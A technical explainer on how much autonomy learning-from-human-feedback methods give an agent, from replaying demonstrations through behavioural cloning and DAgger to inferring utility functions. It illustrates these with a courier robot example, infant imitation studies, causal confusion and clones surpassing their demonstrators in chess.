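# Levels of agent autonomy in learning from human feedback

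## The levels and the ideas they rest on

Learning from human feedback is a part of machine learning in which an artificial agent (a robot, or a program that chooses actions) learns its task from what people do and judge, instead of from a goal fully specified by a programmer. People may show the task, correct an attempt, or say which of two attempts they prefer. None of these inputs settles what the agent should do in every case, and methods differ in how much they leave the agent to work out for itself, which is what "autonomy" means here. They range from repeating what the human did to working out what the human wanted, with the agent tracking its uncertainty, asking questions, and allowing for the chance that the human made a mistake.

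### A courier and a lawn

A small example illustrates the vocabulary. A courier robot records a human walking from one building to another. The human takes 12 steps along a paved path, although crossing the lawn would have taken only 8. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The robot has two hypotheses about what the human cares about. Under hypothesis A, crossing the lawn adds a penalty of 10, perhaps because the human wants the grass left alone. Under hypothesis B, crossing the lawn adds no penalty, and the human took the path for some other reason or for none. Before the walk, the robot gave each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Now it has to make its own delivery to a different building, which is 21 steps away on paving or 12 over the lawn.

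| Trip | Cost on paving | Cost over the lawn if A is true | Cost over the lawn if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's walk | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| The robot's new delivery | 21 | 22 | 12 |

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the courier robot, its position is enough. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state ("at the corner of the lawn, turn left"). A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states with the action the human took in each, such as the recorded walk. A *preference judgment* requires less of the human, who only says which of two behaviours is better, such as two walks by the robot.

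A *reward* is a number for a single step: −1 for each step the courier takes, and another −10 for going onto the grass if A is true. A *utility function* scores whole outcomes by how much the human wants them. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, the utility of a trip is the sum of its rewards:

U = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, r gives the reward for each, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. The courier's trips are short enough to ignore discounting (γ = 1), so the utility of a route is the negative of its cost in the table.

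The last tool is *Bayes' rule*, which tells the robot how far to shift its probabilities after watching the human:

P(A | paving) = P(paving | A)·P(A) / [P(paving | A)·P(A) + P(paving | B)·P(B)]

P(paving | A) is the probability that the human would take the paving if A were true. Suppose that people take the better of two routes eight times in ten. If A is true, the paving is better (12 against 18, where lower is better), so this probability is 0.8. If B is true, the lawn is better, and the human would take the paving only two times in ten. The rule then gives 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the robot raises its probability for A from 50% to 80%. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. The posterior depends on the assumption that this human picks the better route eight times in ten. If the human chose by tossing a coin, the walk would be no evidence and the robot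 would stay at 50%.

### Five levels

1. Copy the demonstration. The human supplies a performance good enough to repeat exactly as it stands, and the agent decides next to nothing. On its new delivery the courier would play back the 12 recorded steps and stop at the wrong door.

2. Generalise the demonstration. The human supplies enough examples to cover the kinds of situation that the agent will meet. The agent decides what to do in situations that nobody showed it, going by their likeness to recorded ones. From a few walks on paving the courier might pick up something like "stay on paving", and it would take the 21 steps.

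3. Infer the utility function. The human supplies behaviour or preference judgments that give away what they want, even if they don't show the best way of getting it. The agent decides which utility function best explains this evidence and then looks for its own way of scoring well on it. A courier that settles on A also takes the paving, since 21 is less than 22. But if the paved way had been 30 steps long, this courier would have crossed the lawn, and one that had learned "stay on paving" would not.

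4. Choose actions and questions under uncertainty. The human supplies the same evidence, and also answers when the agent asks. The agent keeps several utility functions in play, each with its probability, and decides how to act given all of them and whether a question is worth the human's time. The courier could ask about the lawn before it sets out.

5. Allow for the human's limited competence. The human supplies input that may be wrong, and the agent decides how far to trust it. Perhaps the human walked the long way out of habit, or did not know that the lawn was open.

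The levels are ordered by how much the agent decides, not by the merit of the methods. A machine that repeats one movement in a fixed setting all day only needs to copy, and each additional decision the agent takes over is another it can get wrong.

### Where the ordering comes from

The order of the levels follows, with small changes, a scale published in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014). *Programming by Feedback* proposes a way of programming in which the user only compares solutions that the computer offers. It also places earlier methods on two scales, one for how much expertise a method demands of the human and one for how much autonomy it gives the agent.

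On the human side, from the most demanding task to the least, the expert attaches a reward to every state, demonstrates a solution, corrects and improves an attempt by the agent, or ranks two attempts. On the agent side, in order of increasing autonomy, the agent

- computes the best policy for rewards that the human has already written down;
- imitates the demonstration verbatim;
- imitates it with some generalisation and variants;
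- learns the expert's utility function and produces a near-optimal behaviour for it;
- learns the utility function and picks the behaviours it shows for what the expert's reaction will reveal, and for how much that will improve the final solution.

A year later, the workshop slides *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) repeated the scale and added a sixth step at the top, in which the agent accounts for the expert's mistakes. The method in the 2014 paper already did this, but the paper's scale had no separate step for it. The five levels above include this sixth step and leave out the bottom one, where the human has done all the interpreting before the agent starts.

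The human needs less expertise as the agent's autonomy rises. Sebag and colleagues point out that a reward placed only on the goal gives the agent little to guide its search, while designing a more informative reward takes real knowledge of both the task and reinforcement learning. A demonstration spares the human that work, but only if the human can perform the task, and sometimes nobody can. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give the example of swarm robotics, where many robots work together. An expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour, because what each robot should do is unknown. But the expert can often still watch two attempts and rank them.

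The 2015 slides compare the difference to translation. Translating from one's mother tongue into a foreign language takes vocabulary and grammar, but in the other direction one can get a long way by guessing from context. Writing a search query is like the harder direction, and judging whether a result is relevant is like the easier one. Demonstrating and ranking plausibly differ in the same way, although the slides' comparison is an analogy, not a measurement.

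Ranking gives the agent less information than demonstration, though. A demonstration of a hundred steps contains a hundred choices, while a preference judgment contains only one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, estimate that a usable method can ask for a few dozen judgments at most, so the agent has to choose its comparisons well. Akrour and colleagues also describe judgments as unreliable early in a session, when every attempt looks equally hopeless, and near the end, when the attempts are so alike that people mix them up. At the upper levels of the scale, the agent chooses its own questions and models the human's mistakes, partly to compensate for this scarce and unreliable input.

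This account explains the general trend, but calling it a law would be a stretch. On the 2014 scale, the label "inverse reinforcement learning" (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) appears at three levels on the agent's side, from verbatim imitation up to learning the utility function, yet the human gives demonstrations at all three. The human's input therefore limits what the agent can do but does not determine it. The scale also uses the label loosely, since an agent that copies a demonstration exactly infers no reward. Most researchers would now reserve the label for methods that do infer one. The 2015 slides distinguish more clearly between training a policy directly on demonstrations, which they call brittle, and inferring the reward that explains the demonstrations.

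### Autonomy from supervision is something else

Much recent writing on AI agents uses "levels of autonomy" to mean how closely a person oversees the agent while it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. As an operator, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in only for risky or blocked actions, and an observer only watches but can stop the agent.

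How much an agent works out about what the human wants and how much it may do unchecked are separate design choices, so an agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A courier that plays back a recorded walk at night, unattended, has a user in the observer's role, the highest level on the supervision scale, but it decides nothing about what the human wanted. Another courier might infer a utility function, account for its uncertainty, correct for the human's habits, and then wait for approval before each delivery. It does everything on the list of five, but its user is an approver. The scales are not fully independent, since an agent that asks questions needs someone to answer them.

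### Older gradings of imitation

Psychologists and animal behaviour researchers were classifying kinds of copying long before this, and roboticists borrowed from them. The word "imitation" can confuse readers who move between the fields. The Paris group puts it near the bottom of its scale, but psychologists often put it at the top because they take it to require understanding what the action is for.

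Breazeal and Scassellati (2002) reviewed robots that learn from people and found that no taxonomy of social learning was generally accepted. Their simplified list separates imitation, in which the learner acquires a new behaviour from the model, from goal emulation, in which the learner produces the same end product by a different behaviour. It also includes much simpler processes, such as stimulus enhancement, in which the model's behaviour only draws the learner's attention to an object. They give the example of a robot watching someone paint a wall. The robot could move its arm along the same trajectory, perhaps bumping into a wall or a brush, or it could recognise that the goal is to get paint on the wall and that the brush is useful for it. Below all of this they place the animated figures in amusement parks, which only copy, replaying recorded movements with high fidelity and without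 responding to anything around them.

*Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010) sorts robotic methods into three levels: reproducing observed movements, reproducing observed effects on the world, and acting towards an inferred goal. It also reprints a finer classification from the study of animals and children, based on three yes-or-no questions.

| Learner adopts the goal | Learner copies the action | Name if the learner gets the result | Name if not |
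|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | imitation | failed imitation |
| yes | no | goal emulation | goal emulation |
| no | yes | mimicry | mimicry |
| no | no | emulation | other |

Mimicry corresponds to copying a demonstration, and goal inference to inferring a utility function. Reproducing an effect has no exact counterpart among the five levels. An agent that pushes the same block to the same place by its own means does more than copy the recorded movements, but it doesn't infer why anyone wanted the block there. The older gradings have no step for choosing what to ask or for estimating how reliable the model is, although Lopes and colleagues cite studies in which observers inferred the purpose of an action that failed.

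They also describe an experiment that gives reason not to read such gradings as a ranking from worst to best. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then into a hole in the front, and took out a reward. The first action did nothing, but an observer could see this only if the box was transparent rather than opaque. Chimpanzees were much less likely to use the top hole if they had watched with the transparent box. Children of three and four tended to copy both actions with either box. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and explanations range from social motives to a belief that the adult's odd action must do something.

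### The infant, the lamp and the blanket

The experiment closest to the courier's problem concerns 14-month-old infants. *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) had reported that infants would copy a novel act a week after seeing it. About two-thirds of them copied an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box with her forehead. This is puzzling because pressing the box with a hand is easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that, since she hadn't used them, there might be a good reason to use the head.

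They tested this on 27 infants. Each sat on its mother's lap while a woman lit a lamp with her forehead three times. For 13 infants, she had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands visible. For the other 14, she said she was cold, wrapped herself in the blanket and held it shut with both hands. A week later the infants came back and were given the lamp. Two observers who did not know which version an infant had seen scored the first 20 seconds. They counted a head touch if the infant's head touched the lamp or came within 10 cm of it.

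When the woman's hands were free, 9 of 13 infants (69%) touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 3 of 14 (21%) when her hands were occupied. (The 2001 paper prints 75% and 27%, but these do not match its group sizes. Later authors cite the lower figures, which do.) Forgetting does not explain the difference, because 6 of the 11 infants who did not copy in the hands-occupied group pointed at the woman, often giggling. All 27 infants also pressed the lamp with a hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 who copied the head touch had already succeeded with a hand. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action was sensible given the model's constraints, and copy it only if it might also be sensible for them. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) ran a version close to the courier story, in which an adult made a toy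 animal take a particular route to an endpoint, either because a barrier blocked the more direct route or with no barrier present. They also interpreted the results as rational imitation.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) challenged this interpretation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They suspected that the sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket simply distracted the infants. They first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. Then they had the woman wear the blanket through a five-minute warm-up so that infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied as before, but 11 of 15 infants copied her. If infants had been reasoning about her constraints, the rate should have stayed low. The researchers also tried to reduce copying by putting red smileys on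 the table while her hands were free. That result was less convincing, because 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly from either original group.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with a total of 63 children. Their experimenters did not pretend to be cold, so the children had fewer clues about why the hands were covered, and the first study compared groups of only 10 and 20. A third explanation is that infants steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward, and copy more readily when the adult's posture matches. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, dispute the evidence for this explanation. All these groups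 are small. Still, the warm-up result is hard to reconcile with the rational account, and the experiment is weak evidence for claims about what infants understand.

The logic of the original idea holds for a machine regardless of what infants do. If the courier's lawn is fenced, the human is certain to take the paved path whether A or B is true, so both probabilities in Bayes' rule equal 1 and the posterior stays at 50%. The robot learns nothing about the grass from the same 12 steps that moved it to 80% without the fence. Unlike an agent that copies people, an agent that infers what they want therefore has to know what else they could have done.

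Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, built this into a simulated observer. It scores each possible action in three ways, by the observer's own preferences (Q_B, which favours saving energy), by whether the action reproduces the observed effect (Q_E), and by how well it fits the goal that most probably explains the demonstration (Q_I). It then acts on a weighted sum:

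Q = λ_B·Q_B + λ_E·Q_E + λ_I·Q_I, with λ_B + λ_E + λ_I = 1

In the lamp task, the effect score is the same for head and hand, since both light the lamp. The goal score is higher for the head if the demonstrator's hands were free, and the same for both if they were not. With any weight on the inferred goal, the simulated observer copied the head touch more often in the hands-free condition, as the infants did in the original study. Goal inference is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though distraction would be too. The weights also allow for agents between the levels. An observer with some weight on each term partly follows the demonstrator's goal, partly reproduces the effect, and partly does what is easiest for itself.

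## Copying a demonstration and generalising it

### Replay

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to record it and play it back. Factory robots have long worked this way. A technician moves an arm through a weld once, by hand or by remote control, while the controller stores the position of every joint many times a second. The arm then repeats the stored positions for each later weld. The technician's judgment about where the weld should go reaches the arm only through the recording.

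A recording can hold motor commands or positions. Suppose the courier stores only commands, such as "both wheels forward for one second", and repeats them without checking its position. Engineers call this open-loop control. If a worn tyre turns the robot by one extra degree at every step, the errors in its heading add up. After 12 one-metre steps, the robot is about 1.4 metres to the side of the path. For small angles, this drift grows with the square of the number of steps.

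A recording of positions allows correction along the way. At each moment t the controller sends

u(t) = u*(t) + K·(x*(t) − x(t))

where u* is the recorded command, x* the recorded position, x the actual position, and K sets how strongly the robot corrects. The worn tyre now hardly matters, because any drift to the left makes the second term steer right. The robot does need a way to measure its position, and a K small enough that it doesn't overshoot.

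The courier also can't reproduce the human's movements, even from a perfect recording, because the human has legs and the courier has wheels. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Someone has to decide what counts as the same movement on a different body. For an arm, copying the joint angles puts the hand in the wrong place if the robot's forearm is longer, and copying the hand's path may require a joint to bend further than it can. The usual workaround is to demonstrate on the robot's own body, by guiding its arm or steering it remotely, although people tend to be slower and clumsier that way.

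Replay is enough in a fixed setting, such as a factory where jigs hold every part in the same place. The courier's setting can vary. If it has to start from another gate, 10 metres east of the first, replaying the commands leaves it 10 metres east of the door. With feedback, the correction term is very large, so the robot heads straight for the recorded path. It will cross a lawn that is in the way, because neither the recording nor the controller represents the grass, though it may well reach the right door.

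### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning uses the recording as training data for a policy. From the recorded pairs of state and action, (s, a), supervised learning looks for the policy π that best predicts the actions, usually the one with the lowest log loss:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs

A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy assigned the human's action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if the probability was 10%. For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, the loss is often the squared difference between the predicted angle and the human's. Neither loss uses a reward or any account of what the human was trying to do.

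De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the method back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It can be very simple. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a human player of a kart-racing game by shrinking each screen image to 25 by 19 pixels and fitting a weighted sum of the colour values to the player's joystick position. The policy consisted of 1,425 weights and a constant, and it computed a steering command from the image five times a second.

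How well such a policy handles states that nobody demonstrated depends on its input. If the courier's input is its position on a map, a new gate produces coordinates unlike any in the data, and the fitted rule could choose any action there. If the input is the camera image (paving ahead, grass to the left) and the direction of the destination, the new gate may look much like the old one, and the clone has a fair chance of following the paving to the door.

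### How small errors grow

No clone is perfect, and its mistakes do more harm than those of a program that sorts photographs, where one error has no effect on the next photograph. A courier that takes a wrong step has to choose its next action in a place that the demonstrations may not cover. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the clone reaches is called covariate shift.

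A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that, in states the human visits, the clone picks a different action from the human with probability ε. A trip lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the clone never recovers and pays the full cost from then on, which makes T − t + 1 steps counting the mistake itself. Adding up over all t:

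extra cost ≤ ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2 ≤ ε·T²

Ross and colleagues give the limit as εT² and note that the total error does grow this fast on some problems. Doubling the length of a trip can therefore quadruple the error. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the total would be only εT.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data in the states that the clone reaches.

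1. The human demonstrates the task, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the recording.
2. That policy performs the task itself, and the robot records every state it gets into.
3. The human goes through these states and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds. The policy that does best on validation runs is the result.

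In step 2, the human can also keep control for a random share β of the steps, with β shrinking each round. This prevents a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

The bound for a policy trained this way comes from handing over control one step at a time. Compare an agent that follows the learned policy for t steps before the human takes over with one that follows it for t − 1 steps. The two differ in a single action. That action differs from the human's with probability ε, and let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. Each extra step under the learned policy then adds at most u·ε on average, and T steps add at most

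extra cost ≤ u·T·ε

This ε is the error rate in the states the clone visits, so the training data have to come from those states. DAgger keeps ε low by refitting the policy to all the data collected so far. Averaged over the rounds, the successive policies do nearly as well as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected, so at least one of them has a low error rate in the states it visits.

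For a trip of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit for plain cloning is 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra steps. A courier that steps the wrong way loses two steps if the human then takes over, one for the mistake and one to undo it, so u = 2 (ignoring the grass). The limit for DAgger is therefore 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, plus a constant that does not grow with T. At 200 steps, the limits are 40 for cloning and 0.4 plus the constant for DAgger. This comparison favours DAgger a little, since the clone's own states are more varied than the human's and its error rate there may be higher. But even at ten times the error rate, DAgger's limit for 100 steps would be 2 plus the constant, compared with 10 for cloning.

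The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Some policy of the chosen kind must be able to predict the human well in all the states collected, the loss function must be strongly convex, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly with u·T. Mistakes must also be recoverable. At the edge of a cliff, one wrong step means failure on all the remaining steps, so u is as large as T and the bound goes back to εT². The human also has to be available in every round to label situations that they would never have got into.

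In the kart game the track floated in space, and Ross and colleagues counted how often the kart fell off. More laps of human driving made no difference to the plain clone. The laps were much alike and contained hardly any examples of getting back from the edge. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. The platform game Super Mario Bros. showed the same problem more clearly. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the clone had no example to follow when it was right in front of one, and it often got stuck there. With DAgger, the clone got stuck in the early rounds, received labels for those positions, and learned to jump out of them. The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. That fits the theory, since a mistake in that task can spoil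 only one input, the previous letter.

### What later theory changed

For years, researchers took the gap between εT² and uTε as a verdict against plain cloning on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way the earlier analysis counted mistakes. If the clone minimises the log loss and the human always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

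shortfall ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is the reward that the clone loses compared with the human, R is the most that a whole trip can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the trip, T, does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05, R = 1 and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether a trip has 10 steps or 10,000. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T².

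Looking at whole trips shows why. If the human and the clone set out together, they are in the same places until the first step at which they would choose differently. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the human or the clone steers, and the recorded trips are enough to keep it low. A trip with a disagreement loses at most R. The older argument adds up mistakes step by step and treats the rest of the trip as lost after each one, so it can count one ruined trip many times.

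Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with only two states and two actions in which no method, including one that can question the expert at every step, gets its shortfall below the order of T/n. So under their assumptions, DAgger cannot in general beat log-loss cloning. Those assumptions include that Π contains the human's own policy and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. When the human's choices are partly random, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone do worse relative to the expert.

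All of this depends on the clone being able to match the human's action exactly. It can do so when the choice is between left and right, but it will never turn a wheel through precisely the same angle as the human. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Over T steps, the clone's error when it acts is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error that training can achieve in the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns what they call a simple policy, one that is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same randomness (if any) in every state.

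The construction uses systems in which the effect of a push dies away by itself. There are too few demonstrations for the learner to tell which of two such systems it is in, and the expert's corrections keep the expert's own system steady but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it would not be imitation. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands ended up with less error than any of the learned policies.

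This is a worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but it showed no such growth. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states remove the problem, which is consistent with the effect of near-identical laps on the kart. More complicated policies can also remove it. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, so that a small push grows, then in the worst case no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth.

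### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

Some failures have little to do with the number of demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. With the dashboard masked out, the same network has to base its braking on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

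Extra information thus makes the clone worse, but the clone still scores well on held-out demonstrations, because the light accompanies braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in standard test problems by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. Clones given this action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones without it, or never caught up. They also cite results from a realistic driving simulator, where Wang and colleagues compared a clone trained with a record of the car's recent positions to one trained without it.

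| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with the record predicted the demonstrator better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues interpret these numbers in terms of causes, and their interpretation fits the numbers well. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone can predict their actions accurately by repeating the last one, but it drives very badly that way. The 2020 paper *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* calls this special case the "copycat problem".

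If the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, more such recordings cannot show which one causes the other. To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and kept the one that earned the most reward. On two simple control problems, this found them within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert questions also worked on these problems, and took far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one of them. Asking questions did not help on the Atari games, however. The method also needs inputs that divide into separate, meaningful variables, which camera images do not.

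Other papers use different sources of information to identify which inputs influence the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which a demonstration starts and uses the results to mask inputs that do not influence the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking, on the reasonable assumption that people look at what they are responding to.

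### When the demonstrator sees more than the agent

In the dashboard case, the clone receives all the information the driver sees but does not identify which parts matter. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines causal confusion this way. A different problem arises when the human acts on information the agent never receives.

Suppose the courier's destination has a north door and a south door, only one of which is open on a given day. The human gets a message each morning saying which. In the recordings, the human goes north on 70% of days and south on 30%. The robot doesn't get the message, so its best prediction of the human's choice is 70% north and 30% south. If it picks its door with these probabilities, it finds the open one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, while the human is always right. Another thousand recordings wouldn't raise the robot's success rate,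 because they would only confirm the 70%.

DAgger solves part of this problem. The robot would sometimes reach a locked north door, the human would label that state "go to the south door", and the robot would learn to try the other door. But suppose a notice board a few steps off the path also shows which door is open. Reading it makes sense only for someone who doesn't already know. The human does know, so they would never label a state "read the board", and the robot would never learn to do it.

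A clone that takes its own past steps as input can go wrong in a subtler way. In the recordings, everyone who set off north had read the message, and the north door was open. If the clone sets off north by chance, it treats its own guess as proof that the north door is open, because that was always true in its training data. An agent that keeps explicit probabilities for what it cannot see can avoid this by updating them only on what it observes, not on its own choices.

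In practice, the demonstrator often has information that the learner lacks. The planning program that demonstrated Super Mario Bros. had full access to the game's internal state, while the clone received only features of the screen. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose human demonstrators have richer senses than the robot. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not cover such cases, because no policy that works from the robot's inputs can be the human's policy.

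### Language models and robots as clones

Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant, is behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrations are answers written by people or by a stronger model. Training minimises the log loss above. When the model later writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes, so covariate shift applies too.

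Developers now tend to use cloning as a first stage and then train the model on its own output. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a model that runs on the user's device, describes supervised fine-tuning, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes text and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher model in place of the human. The teacher model can also label any number of states at any time, which meets DAgger's most awkward requirement.

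Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out how the methods differ, much as follows.

| Method | Whose behaviour produces the states | What the training signal is |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the teacher's | the teacher's actions |
| DAgger | a mixture that shifts from teacher to student | the teacher's actions |
| On-policy distillation | the student's | the teacher's probabilities for what the student wrote |
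| Reinforcement learning | the student's | a score for the result |

They tested all four on software repair, where an agent searches a codebase, edits it and submits a fix over many turns. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, the DAgger students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation, the next best method. On 100 held-out tasks from the same source as the training data, the smaller student's lead was one task and the larger student's was three.

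These results seem to conflict with the theorem that questions to the expert cannot help in general, which should apply to language models because they use the log loss and share parameters across steps. One explanation is that a small student may be unable to represent its teacher's policy, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. For cases where student and teacher have the same design, Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the teacher makes occasional mistakes, which the student should learn to avoid. If each step of a demonstration goes wrong with probability η, a demonstration of T steps is free of mistakes with probability (1 − η)^T. At η = 2%, that is 13% of demonstrations with 100 steps and about one in 24,000 with 500. They prove that the number of demonstrations plain cloning needs to match the mistake-free teacher grows exponentially with T, while the number needed by a learner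 that has the teacher label the states it reaches itself grows only polynomially. In their experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics, the advantage of this labelling appeared when the teacher was noisy and mostly disappeared when it was not.

Researchers disagree about how well fine-tuned models generalise. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on tasks with one set of rules and tested them on changed rules. The fine-tuned models had memorised the old rules and failed, while models trained by reinforcement learning coped, even when the visual appearance of the task changed. However, reinforcement learning needed a round of fine-tuning first to stabilise the format of the model's answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning generalised well, including to much harder tasks, when the prompts were varied and the demonstrations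 spelled out the reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) acknowledges a gap in models that handle images and text, but tries to close it by filtering the training data. Much of the apparent weakness of fine-tuning seems to have come from the demonstrations. The two methods are still not equal, because reinforcement learning also trains the model in states that its own actions lead to.

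Cloning is also among the most popular ways of training robots, according to Simchowitz and colleagues, and two techniques have become common there. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so they can represent several different ways of doing a task. With action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without looking again. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary clone trained on squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Chunking reintroduces a little open-loop replay, and it seems to help because the clone has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own small errors. The simulation used a system designed to be hard to imitate, so it supports this explanation but does not measure how far robots generalise to new rooms or objects.

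### Can a clone outperform its demonstrators?

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when the demonstrators' skill limits a model that copies them. Suppose several demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every situation. A perfect clone then chooses each action with the average of their probabilities and earns the average of their rewards. That average cannot exceed the highest of their rewards, so the clone never beats the best demonstrator.

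That changes if the clone favours the most common action instead of choosing actions in proportion to what it has learned. Developers of language models control this through a "temperature" setting, and at a temperature near zero the model nearly always takes the most likely option. Choosing the most likely action works like a majority vote. For example, two demonstrators might face two equally common kinds of situation, with ten possible actions in each. Each demonstrator always acts correctly in one kind and picks at random in the other, so each is right 55% of the time. A clone that samples from the average of their behaviour is also right 55% of the time. But in every situation that average gives the correct action a probability of 55% and each of the others 5%, so a clone that takes the most likely action is always right.

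Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained language models on games from the Lichess website in which every player was rated below a limit. The training data contained only the moves as text, not the rules. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. At ordinary temperatures, they played no better than the players they were trained on. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The benefit came mainly from large gains in a small number of positions, presumably those where weaker players make different blunders.

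A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes occasional mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves were less varied in the data with higher rating limits, which is consistent with this explanation, although they could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

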